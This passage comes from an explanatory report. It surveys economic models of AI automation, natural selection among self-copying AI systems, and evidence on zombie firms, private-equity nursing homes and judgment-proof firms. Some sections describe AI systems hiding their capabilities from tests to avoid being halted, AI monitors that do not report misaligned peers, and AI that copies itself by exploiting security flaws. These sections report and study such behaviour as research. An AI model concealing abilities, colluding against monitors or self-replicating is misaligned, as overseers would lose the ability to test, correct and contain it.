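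The example also leaves open who owns the company that reinvests everything. If it has human shareholders, the $131.5 million is theirs, and they can sell shares whenever they want to spend some of it. People lose out if the company has no human owners, or if the owners can never access the money.

A tax could stop the decline. If a government took 3% of the company's wealth every year and gave it to the person to spend, both fortunes would grow by 2% a year and she would keep half of the total. After 100 years she would spend about $435,000 a year, twice as much as without the tax. Total wealth would be $14.5 million instead of almost $139 million, because people would have consumed more. *How to Count AIs* suggests that taxes might distort AI systems' behavior less than people's, since AI systems may have no clear sense of leisure, and notes that people would still have the vote. The vote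 may protect them less if the gradual disempowerment thesis is right that people will lose political influence as they become less useful to the state.

### Lost wages as lost sales

People who own little depend on wages, so companies lose customers when these people lose their jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why competition can drive companies to keep replacing workers even if every company foresees the loss of customers.

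In the model, several identical companies decide at the same time how many tasks to hand over to AI, and each task is harder to automate than the last. Workers spend part of their wages on the industry's product, while the owners spend nothing on it. The companies share the industry's sales equally.

Suppose there are seven companies. A worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70 before the cost of integrating the AI. The worker who loses the task recovers $30 from other sources, for a net loss of $70. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's product, so its sales fall by $35. The company that automated the task bears only a seventh of this loss, or $5, so it will automate any task that costs less than $65 to integrate. If the seven companies decided together, they would count the full $35 loss and automate only tasks that cost less than $35 to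 integrate.

If the cost of integration rises steadily from $0 for the first task to $100 for the last, competing companies automate 65% of their tasks, while cooperating companies would automate 35%. Both companies and workers would be better off at the lower level. Compared with no automation, each company's profit rises by about $1.60 per task under competition and would rise by about $6.10 under cooperation. Workers' total income falls to 54.5% of its original level under competition and would fall to 75.5% under cooperation.

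In other cases, automation leaves the companies worse off than if none of them had automated. Suppose AI costs $80 per task and integration is free. Each company saves $20 per task it automates and bears $5 of the resulting lost sales, so it automates everything. But once all seven have done so, each has lost $35 of sales for every $20 it saved.

In the first example, the company that does the most to protect everyone's sales is the most likely to go bankrupt. If one of the seven companies refuses to automate while the others automate 65% of their tasks, its sales fall as much as theirs do, but it still pays full wages. Its profit drops by $19.50 per task, while each of the others gains about $4.90.

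Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider whether falling profits would solve the problem by driving companies out until the industry reached an efficient size. In general they wouldn't. Even after some companies go bankrupt, each survivor still has an incentive to automate too much, because it bears only part of the loss in sales that its automation causes. The excess automation shrinks as companies leave, but in the first example it disappears only when a single company is left.

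Of the policies in the paper, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In the first example, the right tax would be $30 per automated task, which is the amount of sales that rivals lose. A basic income wouldn't change the companies' decisions, because it adds the same amount to sales however much they automate. However, the paper's benchmark is the companies' combined profit. For the link between a firm's survival and human welfare, the money that a basic income gives customers may matter more than the exact amount of automation.

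The model is deliberately simple, with one industry, one period and identical companies. If displaced workers found jobs that paid as well as their old ones, companies would no longer automate too much, and if the new jobs paid better, companies would automate too little. Better AI worsens the excess automation in the model because each company tries to take sales from the others, but the calculation leaves out how much more people could buy at lower prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a weakness in the economy, not a crisis already under way. A telltale sign of excess automation would be falling profits during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors.

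Spending by owners would reduce the excess without eliminating it. Machine demand could be more troubling. In the model, sales to buyers other than the industry's own workers add a fixed amount to revenue. If machine purchases raised that amount as workers lost their wages, profits would hold up and the telltale sign would never appear, even as people bought less and less.

### The sudden end of human-only firms

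*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which companies made up of people, AI systems or both compete. People with a given skill are in limited supply, while companies can rent any number of copies of an AI model at a fixed price. A company's output depends on how skilled its members are and how well they coordinate. Larger teams can divide up the work, but they lose more to misunderstandings and handoffs. Because the companies in this economy are identical, one type can't replace another.

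The example includes six coders, who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers with the opposite scores. A company needs both skills. A team of three coders and three writers averages 5 in each and produces 13.8 units per person, nearly three times as much as a team of six coders. Combining skills in this way is why human companies can beat an AI that is better than any one of their members. An AI that scores 4 for both tasks is more useful alone than any coder or writer, but the mixed team is more useful than the AI.

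Suppose each AI copy costs 1 unit to run and people won't work for less than 1. Imas and colleagues keep the AI's task scores at 4 and gradually improve its coordination. With a coordination score of 0.80, the best AI-only company produces 12.2 units per copy. At 0.85 it produces 13.7, slightly less than the human team, and at 0.86 it produces 14.1. Around this point AI-only production becomes cheaper, the human-only companies disappear, and the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero.

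But if people and AI work best in the same company, the company replaces people gradually as AI improves. In another of the paper's examples, a mixed company cuts its coders and writers from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of workers) to zero as the AI's task scores rise from 3 to about 3.3. Displacement is sudden when people and AI work better in separate companies, so that one kind of company can undercut the other.

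Records of failed companies would give little warning of a sudden displacement, because the human companies break even until shortly before they disappear. Wages would be a better guide, because in the paper's general result for this case, the wages human companies can pay fall steadily as AI improves, until their workers earn no more than they could get without the job.

The model's standard for success is total surplus, which is what buyers would be willing to pay for the output minus the cost of making it. By that standard, the end of the human-only companies is an improvement. Demand in the model doesn't depend on wages, so sales don't fall when twelve people lose their jobs, and the effect at the center of *The AI Layoff Trap* can't occur. The calculation also doesn't depend on whether the buyers are people. Human buyers would benefit from cheaper output, and some might keep human companies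 alive by paying extra for human work. If the buyers were machines, the same companies would fail in the same way, and people would gain only through what they owned.

Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts, and they consider today's AI systems fairly poor at coordinating. If AI coordination improved past a further threshold, larger companies would always be more productive than smaller ones, and a single giant AI company would come to serve almost all of a very large market. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, limited capacity and competition among AI providers to prevent this in practice. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a single company doesn't automate too much, because it bears the whole resulting loss of sales. But customers it served badly would have no competitor to turn to, and no rival could take over its equipment if it went bankrupt.

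## Models of selection among machines that copy themselves

In the models so far, companies decide how much AI to use. A different problem arises if AI systems help make more AI systems, because the kinds that make the most copies of themselves will become more common whether or not they benefit people.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that competition between companies would make the most influential AI systems selfish, even if some developers built altruistic ones. He expected AI systems to differ, to multiply at different rates and to resemble the systems they were copied from, which is enough for natural selection. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent only not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it does better whenever an undetected offense is profitable, and other companies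 copy it. Later models of related problems clarify which assumptions such a conclusion needs.

### An economy whose machines build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) starts with an ordinary economy that has three goods: hardware, electricity and a consumption good. Firms use hardware and electricity to produce output, which can become either new hardware or consumption goods. The supply of electricity is fixed. Hardware lasts one period, so the economy has to replace all of it each period. People own the electricity and the firms and want to consume as much as possible.

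Suppose the consumption good is bread, there are 100 units of electricity, and total output is 4 × machines × electricity / (machines + electricity).

| Machines | Total output | Output needed to replace the machines | Loaves of bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 133 | 50 | 83 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 267 | 200 | 67 |
| 300 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The best number of machines is 100. Each machine then uses one unit of electricity and makes a replacement for itself and a loaf of bread. If a loaf, a machine and a unit of electricity each cost $1, a firm with one machine spends $2 and earns $2, so it breaks even.

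Ely and Szentes then add AI, which they model as software that determines how a machine divides its output. The software contains a number, h, and the machine makes h copies of itself before using the rest of its electricity to make bread. Each copy carries the same software. People can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug a machine.

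In the best outcome, h is 1 for every machine. Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.01, each making 1.01 copies and 0.99 loaves. Ely and Szentes ask whether this variant would spread. They call an outcome evolutionarily stable if a small number of slightly different machines cannot take over, an idea John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain animal behavior. Ordinary machines exactly replace themselves, so their fitness is 1, and any variant with a fitness above 1 will spread.

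### Transparent and opaque machines

If buyers can see what software a machine runs, each kind of machine can have its own price. Suppose machines that make more than one copy have a price of zero. A firm that got the 1.01 machine for free would pay $1 for electricity and make 99 cents' worth of bread, plus worthless copies. It would lose a cent, so it would leave the machine unplugged, and the variant would die out. In this case the profit motive corrects the error by the standard of the people who eat the bread.

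Transparency makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. If buyers paid $1 for every kind of machine, the firm with the 1.01 machine would earn $1.01 from copies and 99 cents from bread. It would break even like any other firm, and the variant would spread. Ely and Szentes prove that some set of prices keeps the best outcome stable, but a competitive market can also have other prices.

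If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. The 1.01 variant then grows by 1% per generation. If it starts as one machine in a million, it catches up in number with the ordinary machines after about 1,400 generations. That would take 27 years if a generation lasted a week and two months if it lasted an hour.

The only stable outcome in this case is the last row of the table. There are 300 machines, each gets a third of a unit of electricity, and each makes one copy of itself and no bread. No variant can do better, because a machine's share of electricity isn't enough to make more than one copy. Suppose an error produced a machine that made 0.9 copies and a tenth of a loaf. It would be the only machine that made anything people wanted, and its owner would earn a profit, but its kind would shrink by 10% per generation.

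No firm goes bankrupt in this outcome, because every firm has zero revenue and zero costs. Machines and electricity cost nothing because their output is worthless. Owning everything doesn't help people either. In the earlier example of bread and compute, people who owned all the energy were safe because the machine buyer had to pay them for it. Here there is no machine demand and nobody outbids anyone, so people still own all the electricity but it is worthless.

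### Buyers with imperfect information

Real buyers would know something about a machine's performance, so in the last version of the model, a buyer sees a noisy count of the copies that a seller's machine made. The reading is h + X, where h is the true count and X is a random error between −a and a. If a is 0.1, an ordinary machine gives readings between 0.9 and 1.1. A reading of 1.2 proves that the machine is faulty, but a reading of 1.05 doesn't, so buyers still pay the full price.

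A variant that makes h copies escapes detection if h + X is at most 1 + a, which means that X must be at most 1 + a − h. Let G(x) be the probability that the error is no larger than x. The variant then passes with probability G(1 + a − h), and copies that pass get as much electricity as ordinary machines. The worst that can happen to the other copies is that buyers scrap them all. So the variant's fitness is at least:

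h × G(1 + a − h)

Making more copies raises the first factor and lowers the second. To see which effect wins for very small changes, Ely and Szentes take the derivative with respect to h:

G(1 + a − h) − h × g(1 + a − h)

Here g is the density of the error, which measures how likely errors of each size are. At h = 1, the first term is G(a), which equals 1 because the error never exceeds a. The second term is g(a). If the density is continuous, it falls to zero at the edge of the range, so g(a) is 0 and the derivative is 1. A tiny increase in copying therefore raises fitness one for one and adds almost no risk of detection. Some variant is close enough to the ordinary machine to spread, however precise the readings are.

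For example, suppose the density is a triangle that peaks at zero and falls linearly to zero at −0.1 and 0.1. A machine that makes 1% extra copies passes 99.5% of the time, so its fitness is at least 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, and it spreads. A machine that makes 5% extra copies passes only 87.5% of the time, and the lower bound on its fitness is about 0.92. The bound stays above 1 for variants that make up to almost 2% extra copies.

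Once again, the only stable outcome is 300 machines and no bread. Ely and Szentes stress that this holds even if the readings are almost perfect. But better readings do slow the spread. If the largest possible error is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the best bound on fitness that any variant can reach is about 1.00005. At that rate, a variant would need about 276,000 generations to grow from one machine in a million to half of the total, compared with about 2,800 at a fitness of 1.005. The model includes nobody who could notice the change and respond. It also doesn't describe the path from the first successful variant to zero consumption, so it gives no estimate of how long the whole decline would take.

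### What the result rests on

The proof requires a continuous density. If all errors between −0.1 and 0.1 are instead equally likely, the density drops abruptly from 5 to 0 at the edge, so even a tiny increase in copying carries a noticeable risk.

| Extra copies | Fitness bound with triangular errors | Fitness bound with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 0.960 |
| 2% | 1.000 | 0.918 |
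| 5% | 0.919 | 0.788 |

With uniform errors, the bound is below 1 for every variant that makes extra copies, so the proof fails. The best outcome may still be unstable, because the bound assumes that buyers scrap every batch of copies with a suspicious reading. The 1% variant dies out if they do, but it still spreads if they scrap fewer than about a fifth of those batches and treat the rest as normal.

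Buyers in the model also accept every batch that could have come from an ordinary machine. A stricter rule would work even with triangular errors. Suppose a regulator scrapped every batch with a reading above 1.095. Machines that made 1.005 copies would lose about 0.5% of them and exactly replace themselves. Machines that made more or fewer copies would decline in number. People would get about 0.5% less bread than in the best outcome, and the economy would be stable. Competing buyers wouldn't adopt this rule on their own, because almost every batch with a reading of 1.097 comes from an ordinary machine and is worth the full price.

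Another assumption is that new hardware always gets its software from the machine that built it. Companies that run AI models today can load each copy from a stored file. If people wiped every new machine and installed the original software, a copying error would last only one generation, but a fault in the original would remain. Ely and Szentes say their machines also represent AI that promotes the spread of AI in less literal ways. An AI system that manages a bakery might recommend slightly more of its developer's products than the bakery needs, and the developer would have little reason to fix that.

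Copying must also be nearly exact. If more than 1% of the 1.01 machine's copies reverted to ordinary software, the variant would fail to replace itself even with no monitoring. Software can easily be copied this accurately, but accurate copying also makes new variants rare.

Finally, each machine makes a fixed number of copies before it makes any bread. Ely and Szentes expect their results to hold for more flexible software, since flexibility gives variants more ways to invade. This is a good reason to think the best outcome is fragile, but the same flexibility could also upset the outcome in which no bread is made. Suppose a variant always split its output evenly between copies and bread. If buyers could recognize it, they would give it plenty of electricity, which costs nothing in that economy. With enough electricity, each machine in the example can make almost four units of output, so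 the variant would make almost two copies of itself and almost two loaves. It would be profitable and grow quickly. People might also have an older way of baking bread without self-copying machines, and free electricity would make it very profitable.

*An Economy of AI Agents* describes the model as a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, since a competitive market produces an outcome that is worse for everyone. But it leaves open which AI agents competition favors. One complication is that an agent's value to a buyer can depend on which agents other companies use. For example, a developer might sell pricing agents that are good at keeping prices high when they deal with each other. As these agents became more common, every company that bought one would earn more, and its customers would pay higher prices. Selection would then harm customers even though people had chosen every copy.

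### Sanctions against AI that leaves people nothing

The machines in Ely and Szentes's model harm people by making too many machines. Aydin Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* has a simpler model, in which an aligned AI variant gives people a share of its resources and a misaligned variant keeps everything. Each variant grows in proportion to what it keeps, so the misaligned variant grows faster unless something penalizes it.

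Suppose aligned variants leave 20% of their resources to people and keep 80%, while a misaligned variant leaves people nothing. Monitors detect the misaligned variant with a probability of 0.5, and it then loses 80% of its resources. The expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, so it keeps 60% on average, grows more slowly than the aligned variants and dies out. In general, misaligned variants spread if and only if the expected sanction is smaller than the share that aligned variants leave to people. More generous AI systems therefore need a larger expected sanction to protect them, and if they left people half of their resources, 40% wouldn't be enough.

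The outcome also depends on who does the monitoring. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, and misaligned ones don't report anybody, detection becomes less likely as misalignment spreads.

| Misaligned share of AI systems | Probability of detection | Expected sanction | Resources misaligned variants keep | Resources aligned variants keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
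| 25% | 0.375 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 0.125 | 10% | 90% | 80% |

The tipping point is a misaligned share of 1 − 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 50%. Misaligned variants die out below it and take over above it. Mohseni recommends monitors from outside the population. In the example, they would keep the expected sanction at 40%, so misaligned variants would die out even if they started at 90% of the population. *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which is a further weakness of using them as monitors.

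Detection might also get worse as AI improves. In another part of Mohseni's paper, people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding its abilities is easy enough, every capable AI that benefits from continuing to run will hide them, whether or not it is aligned, and people will then learn little from tests about its abilities or intentions.

### Customers and bankruptcy as sanctions

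In this model, Mohseni counts any loss to a misaligned variant as a sanction, including the loss of customers. Ordinary market competition could therefore, in principle, impose sanctions without an official monitor.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that people discover an AI-run company leaves them nothing, and that all its human customers leave if they do. If people account for 80% of its sales, and its resources shrink in line with sales, the penalty is the same as in the example and the company does worse than an aligned one. At 40% of sales, the expected penalty is 20%, which cancels what the company saved. Below 40%, the company does better than an aligned one. Its other customers are AI-run companies, which have no reason to leave a supplier that treats them well.

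Customers also need to know which AI they are dealing with. People and companies have legal identities and records, but *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that AI agents so far lack a comparable system and might be able to erase or falsify their records. If a misaligned variant can reappear under a new name, customers who leave one company may end up with another that runs the same software.

Bankruptcy on its own is more likely to remove an aligned company than a misaligned one with the same sales, because the aligned company gives away a fifth of its resources and has less money left to pay its debts. Bankruptcy punishes the misaligned company only if something else, such as a boycott or a court judgment, first turns the company's harm into lost sales or a debt. If liquidation then took everything the company had, a detection probability just above 0.2 would be enough to stop the misaligned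 variant. But the penalty would have to reach the variant's resources, and other companies could go on using the same AI.

Mohseni's results on dependence explain why people's leverage might decline in any case. An AI that doesn't care about people and could produce 80% as much without them would give up at most 20% of its resources to keep their cooperation. In one of the paper's examples, people need a third of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, so they couldn't get enough through exchange alone. They could get the rest only by threatening to deprive the AI of at least another 13% of its output.

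Competition between AI systems doesn't change this limit. If several of them bid for people's cooperation, the bids can rise to 20%, which is the full value of what people supply. At that point the winner would do just as well without people. But if several groups of people can supply the same thing, they underbid each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal.

Goodwill among AI systems faces a similar problem. If several of them care about people, each benefits when another spends resources on supporting people. Those that spend more on people keep less and so grow more slowly. Mohseni shows that what people receive eventually falls to the pre-AI standard of living or below if even one AI with some resources cares too little. One well-aligned AI can't make up for the others forever, because its share of all resources keeps shrinking.

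If selection works against people, speeding it up makes things worse for them. Mohseni simulated a gradual transition from AI that depends on people to AI that doesn't. At the start, highly aligned variants made up 80% of the population and completely misaligned ones made up 1%. The average person's welfare fell below its pre-AI level about 75% of the way through the transition when the mix of variants was fixed, at 68% with slow selection, at 49% with medium selection, and at 29% with fast selection. The simulation assumes that variants grow by keeping resources for their own goals, so it can't show that real markets would favor such variants. If customers paid a large enough premium for AI that treats people well, faster selection would help people.

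### Breeding AI systems

Mohseni also counts it as a sanction when developers retire a misaligned variant, and compares this to the domestication of animals. The comparison comes from Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks. They agree that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but so do dogs. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or kept those dogs from breeding, and the result was many tame and obedient breeds. So these conditions alone don't imply selfishness, which depends on who controls reproduction and what they select for. When Boudry and Friederich wrote, people decided which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 hadn't produced GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

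They also argue that companies developing AI borrow each other's ideas and redesign whole systems, whereas evolution in nature mostly adds up small inherited changes. In Ely and Szentes's model, the dangerous variants are the ones that differ very little from ordinary machines, so if new kinds of AI came only in large steps, buyers could catch most of the harmful ones. But developers also make many small adjustments, and buyers could easily miss a small bias toward using more AI.

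Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, in reply to the objection that ruthless competition would override developers' good intentions. Airlines that neglected safety risked losing customers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. In Mohseni's terms, customers and courts together imposed the sanction for neglecting safety.

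Aviation is a favorable case, though. Crashes are hard to hide, and most of the people who die in them are customers. An AI-run company that sells only to other AI-run companies could harm people who have never bought anything from it and so can't respond by switching to a competitor. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that competition makes technology safer when consumers want safety or when regulation and liability push companies toward it.

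In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, which distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. They object that anyone can copy and modify AI models whose files are public, so many users and competitors shape which versions spread. They add that markets can reward a fast release over a safe one. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replied that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced a great variety of crops and dogs, and similar variety in AI would make it less likely that all AI will become selfish in the same way. This is less reassuring if the breeders are all companies under pressure to cut costs,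 because they would then select by the same criterion.

Breeders can also select only for traits they can observe. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that tests of an AI's behavior can miss rare but catastrophic failures, a version of the problem with noisy readings. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may have to judge AI by its behavior and that this carries some risk, but points out that people bred animals for millennia without understanding genetics. In an earlier paper, he and Friederich mention that breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous potatoes.

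They also disagree about how close AI is to reproducing without human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws in other computers to do so. They concede that this ability didn't evolve, but it could allow evolution without human control to begin. Boudry expects that some AI systems will eventually "go feral", as escaped domestic animals do. He compares them to computer viruses, which defenders have contained for decades without eliminating them. Both sides would ban the release of AI agents that copy themselves. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when a system has become able to evolve.

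For human welfare, the breeders' goals matter more than whether selection is deliberate. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems in charge of their own development would probably plan it, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But their argument doesn't imply that these systems would plan it for people's benefit, and human breeders don't always do so either. Boudry accepts that companies may select AI for its power to hold people's attention, much as tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive, but attributes the harm to the pursuit of profit rather than to evolution. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could face more selection pressure in future as developers and users replace them based on how they perform after release. If most of those users were AI-run companies with no human customers, the companies would keep the agents that performed best for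 them.

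## Records of which firms exit and what harm they leave unpaid

These models all assume some relation between a firm's growth and what it does for people. Economists can measure parts of that relation using records of real firms. Every firm in these records had human customers, workers and owners, so the most informative cases for an AI-run economy are those where one of these groups had little influence.

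### Efficiency and demand

Many studies of which firms survive can't distinguish efficient firms from firms that charge high prices. They measure productivity as the revenue a firm gets from its inputs, because accounts record sales in dollars rather than quantities. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying American plants that made one of eleven fairly uniform products, including white bread, ready-mixed concrete and gasoline, for which they could observe quantities and prices separately. They could then calculate each plant's physical productivity, which is how much it makes from its inputs, as well as its revenue productivity, which also depends on its prices.

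Suppose two bakeries each spend $10,000 a month before rent. The first makes 12,000 loaves and sells them for 90 cents each, which brings in $10,800. The second makes 9,000 loaves and sells them for $1.25 each, which brings in $11,250. The second has higher revenue productivity, although the first is more efficient because it makes more loaves with the same spending. If each pays $1,000 a month in rent, the first loses $200 and the second makes a profit of $250.

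In the data, plants with high physical productivity tended to charge lower prices, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Efficiency and strong demand both help a plant survive, but they have opposite links to price. Foster and colleagues concluded that earlier studies, which used revenue alone, had understated the effects of both on survival. New plants also charged less than established ones, so those studies had made newcomers look less efficient than they were.

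In an economy without human customers, selection for efficiency could continue, because a plant that needs less flour and power per loaf has lower costs whoever buys the bread. Selection on demand would probably change, because it depends on who the buyers are. The second bakery survives whether people pay $1.25 for its bread because they love it or because the next bakery is ten miles away. If the buyers were AI-run companies, the plants with strong demand would be those that made what these companies wanted, and these data don't show what that would be.

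*Trade Reforms and Market Selection*, by Eslava, Haltiwanger and colleagues, splits the profit margins of Colombian manufacturing plants into productivity, demand, input costs and mark-ups (how far prices exceed costs). All four helped to explain which plants closed. Colombia's trade reform changed tariffs by different amounts in different sectors, and afterwards the four factors had a stronger effect where foreign competition had increased more. Competition strengthened selection but didn't change the standard by which firms survived. Stronger selection is good for customers when it favours productive plants, but less clearly good when a plant stays open because its customers have nowhere else to go.

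### Insolvent firms that lenders kept alive

Selection also requires failing firms to shrink or close, and in Japan in the 1990s many didn't. Stock prices fell about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Many companies could no longer repay their banks, but the banks kept lending to them. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) calls these companies zombies.

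The banks had a reason to do this because international rules required them to hold a minimum amount of capital. A bank that called in a bad loan had to write off the loss, which could push it below that minimum. It usually had to set aside 70% of a loan's value if it classified the loan as "at risk", but at most 15% if it restructured the loan, for example by lowering the interest rate. A weak bank could therefore look financially stronger by keeping an insolvent customer in business, while it hoped that the customer would recover or the government would step in.

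Banks and borrowers don't advertise subsidized loans, so Caballero and colleagues had to infer them. For each listed company, they calculated the lowest interest bill an excellent borrower could expect, using the banks' prime rates for loans and the lowest recent rate on convertible bonds. For example, a company with $40 million in short-term loans, at a prime rate of 2%, and $60 million in long-term loans, at 3%, should pay at least $2.6 million a year. If it pays only $1.5 million, its bank is probably subsidizing it, and the company counts as a zombie. The definition excludes profits because otherwise industries full of zombies would have been unprofitable by definition. It misses some subsidies, such as a new loan at a normal rate that the company uses to pay off an old one.

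By the early 2000s, about 30% of listed companies in manufacturing, construction, real estate, trade and services were zombies by this measure, and held about 15% of the assets. Healthy companies invested less and added fewer jobs in industries with more zombies. Caballero and colleagues estimate that investment was between 4% and 36% lower per year, depending on the industry, than it would have been if the share of zombies had stayed at its historical average.

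Suppose a bank had kept the insolvent bakery from the first section open. The bakery could keep selling bread below cost and paying bakers it should have let go. The second baker would then face lower bread prices and higher wages, and might never open her own shop. Caballero and colleagues cite two studies in which the firms that closed in many Japanese industries were more productive than the ones that survived. Another study they cite found that selection still worked to some extent, at least among small firms, where poor performers paid higher interest rates and were more likely to close.

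Zombie firms helped their customers, who paid less, and their employees, who kept their jobs, though Caballero and colleagues call the banks' support "a very inefficient program to sustain employment." Without human employees, zombie firms would still harm the economy but would no longer preserve people's jobs.

The Japanese case also gives little reason to expect AI lenders to be stricter. The banks were responding to capital rules, and an AI system told to protect a bank's capital would have had the same reason to keep lending. Earlier research by Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren, which Caballero and colleagues describe, found that banks were more likely to support poor performers if they were weak themselves or belonged to the borrower's business group. An AI-run company with a lender in its own group might survive in the same way. Lenders make these choices before a judge is involved, although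 judges also affect which firms survive. But the evidence comes from listed companies in one country after an unusually large crash, and the government guaranteed the banks' deposits. Lenders without such a guarantee might run out of money sooner.

### Nursing homes and their patients

Even a firm that nobody props up can do well by satisfying whoever pays it while serving other people badly. American nursing homes get about 75% of their revenue from the government, through Medicare, which insures people over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes. Both programs pay a set daily rate regardless of the quality of care. Of the industries in these records, nursing homes come closest to an economy in which firms aren't paid by the people they serve.

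*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when private equity firms bought nursing homes. These firms buy companies mainly with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. Their managers keep about a fifth of the gains, so they have an unusually strong interest in profit. The data cover 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays and about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes between 2000 and 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of these homes. About one in six patients died during the stay or within 90 days of leaving.

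A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes shows that the death rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, after a buyout. But the homes also began admitting healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the fact that patients tend to choose a home near where they live, at a median distance of 4.8 miles. Living five miles closer to a private equity home, relative to the nearest other home, raised the chance of going there by 2.6 percentage points, while patients' health hardly varied with distance. Distance therefore works a bit like a lottery that sends similar patients to different owners. Using this method, they estimated that private equity ownership raised the death rate by about 2 percentage points, or 11%, which implies about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

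Changes in care help explain the deaths. The nursing assistants and practical nurses who do most of the daily work spent about 3% fewer hours per patient. Registered nurses spent 10% more, but they provide only a small part of the care. The homes also kept patients with very short stays for longer, and Medicare pays the full price only for the first 20 days. Official quality ratings fell only at homes that got more of their revenue from Medicare than most. Earlier studies had found that patients barely respond to these ratings, so a home had little to lose from a bad one. Co-author Constantine Yannelis told Quartz that "the incentive structure is misaligned" in *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*.

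Private equity buyouts have done better in other industries, where Gupta and colleagues cite studies showing improved product quality and workplace safety. Most of these industries had little government subsidy and customers who could judge what they were buying. This contrast is the best evidence here that the effect of the profit motive depends on who pays and how well they can judge what they buy. However, the research on nursing homes is mixed. A study of five chains in Ohio found little sign of worse care after buyouts, though it didn't look at deaths. Another study found that buyouts increased nursing time where homes faced many competitors and reduced it where they faced few, so competition may protect patients even when the government pays.

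Bankruptcy did little to correct poor care at HCR ManorCare, one of the largest nursing home chains. The private equity firm Carlyle bought the chain in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. In 2011 it sold the chain's real estate for $6.1 billion, and the homes had to start paying rent. A *Washington Post* investigation found that care got worse after that sale. The chain went bankrupt in 2018 because it couldn't pay its rent and interest. Carlyle had already sold the buildings by then, and the creditors' claims were not for poor care.

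An economy run by AI could be worse for people than today's, because Medicare at least tries to buy care for its patients, and voters can demand that it change its rules. A company whose only customers are other AI-run companies has no customer with that aim. But nursing home patients are often ill or confused, and some of the harm may come from that rather than from who pays. The study can't separate these causes, and it doesn't measure whether homes with more deaths survived longer. By 2015, private equity firms owned about a tenth of for-profit homes, but they had gained this share by buying homes, not by driving others into bankruptcy.

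### Harm that exceeds a firm's assets

A law that makes firms pay for the harm they cause can bring profit and welfare closer together, but only up to the amount the firms can pay. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes, so liability does little to deter it. Such firms take too few precautions and engage in too much dangerous activity, as the legal economist Steven Shavell explained in his 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

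Suppose an oil well has a 2% chance of a leak that would do $5 million of damage to a town's groundwater. Better casing costs $30,000 and cuts the chance to 1%. It prevents $50,000 of damage on average, so it is worth the cost. A driller with $10 million would have to pay for all the damage, so it buys the casing. A driller with $200,000 can't lose more than that. The casing would save it only 1% of $200,000, or $2,000, so it doesn't buy the casing.

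| | Large driller | Small driller | Small driller with insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of casing | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Average payment for leaks, or premium | $50,000 | $4,000 | $50,000 |
| Total cost to the driller | $80,000 | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Average damage to the town | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

If both drillers want to lease the same land, the small one can offer up to $76,000 more even though its well is twice as dangerous, so competition favors the firm that can't pay for a leak. If its well leaks, bankruptcy removes the small driller, but the town still bears $4.8 million of the damage. There is no leak 49 times out of 50, and the driller then keeps what it saved and can lease more land. A large driller could get the same advantage by putting each well into a separate company with few assets.

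None of this depends on human psychology. An AI system minimizing a small driller's costs would also skip the casing, and might do it more consistently than a human owner with friends in the town.

In the last column, the law requires the small driller to carry insurance for the full damage. An insurer that can check the well would charge at least $100,000 without the casing and $50,000 with it. The driller now saves $50,000 in premiums by spending $30,000 on the casing, and its advantage over the large driller disappears. Real insurers also charge for inspections and paperwork, which can make some otherwise worthwhile wells unprofitable.

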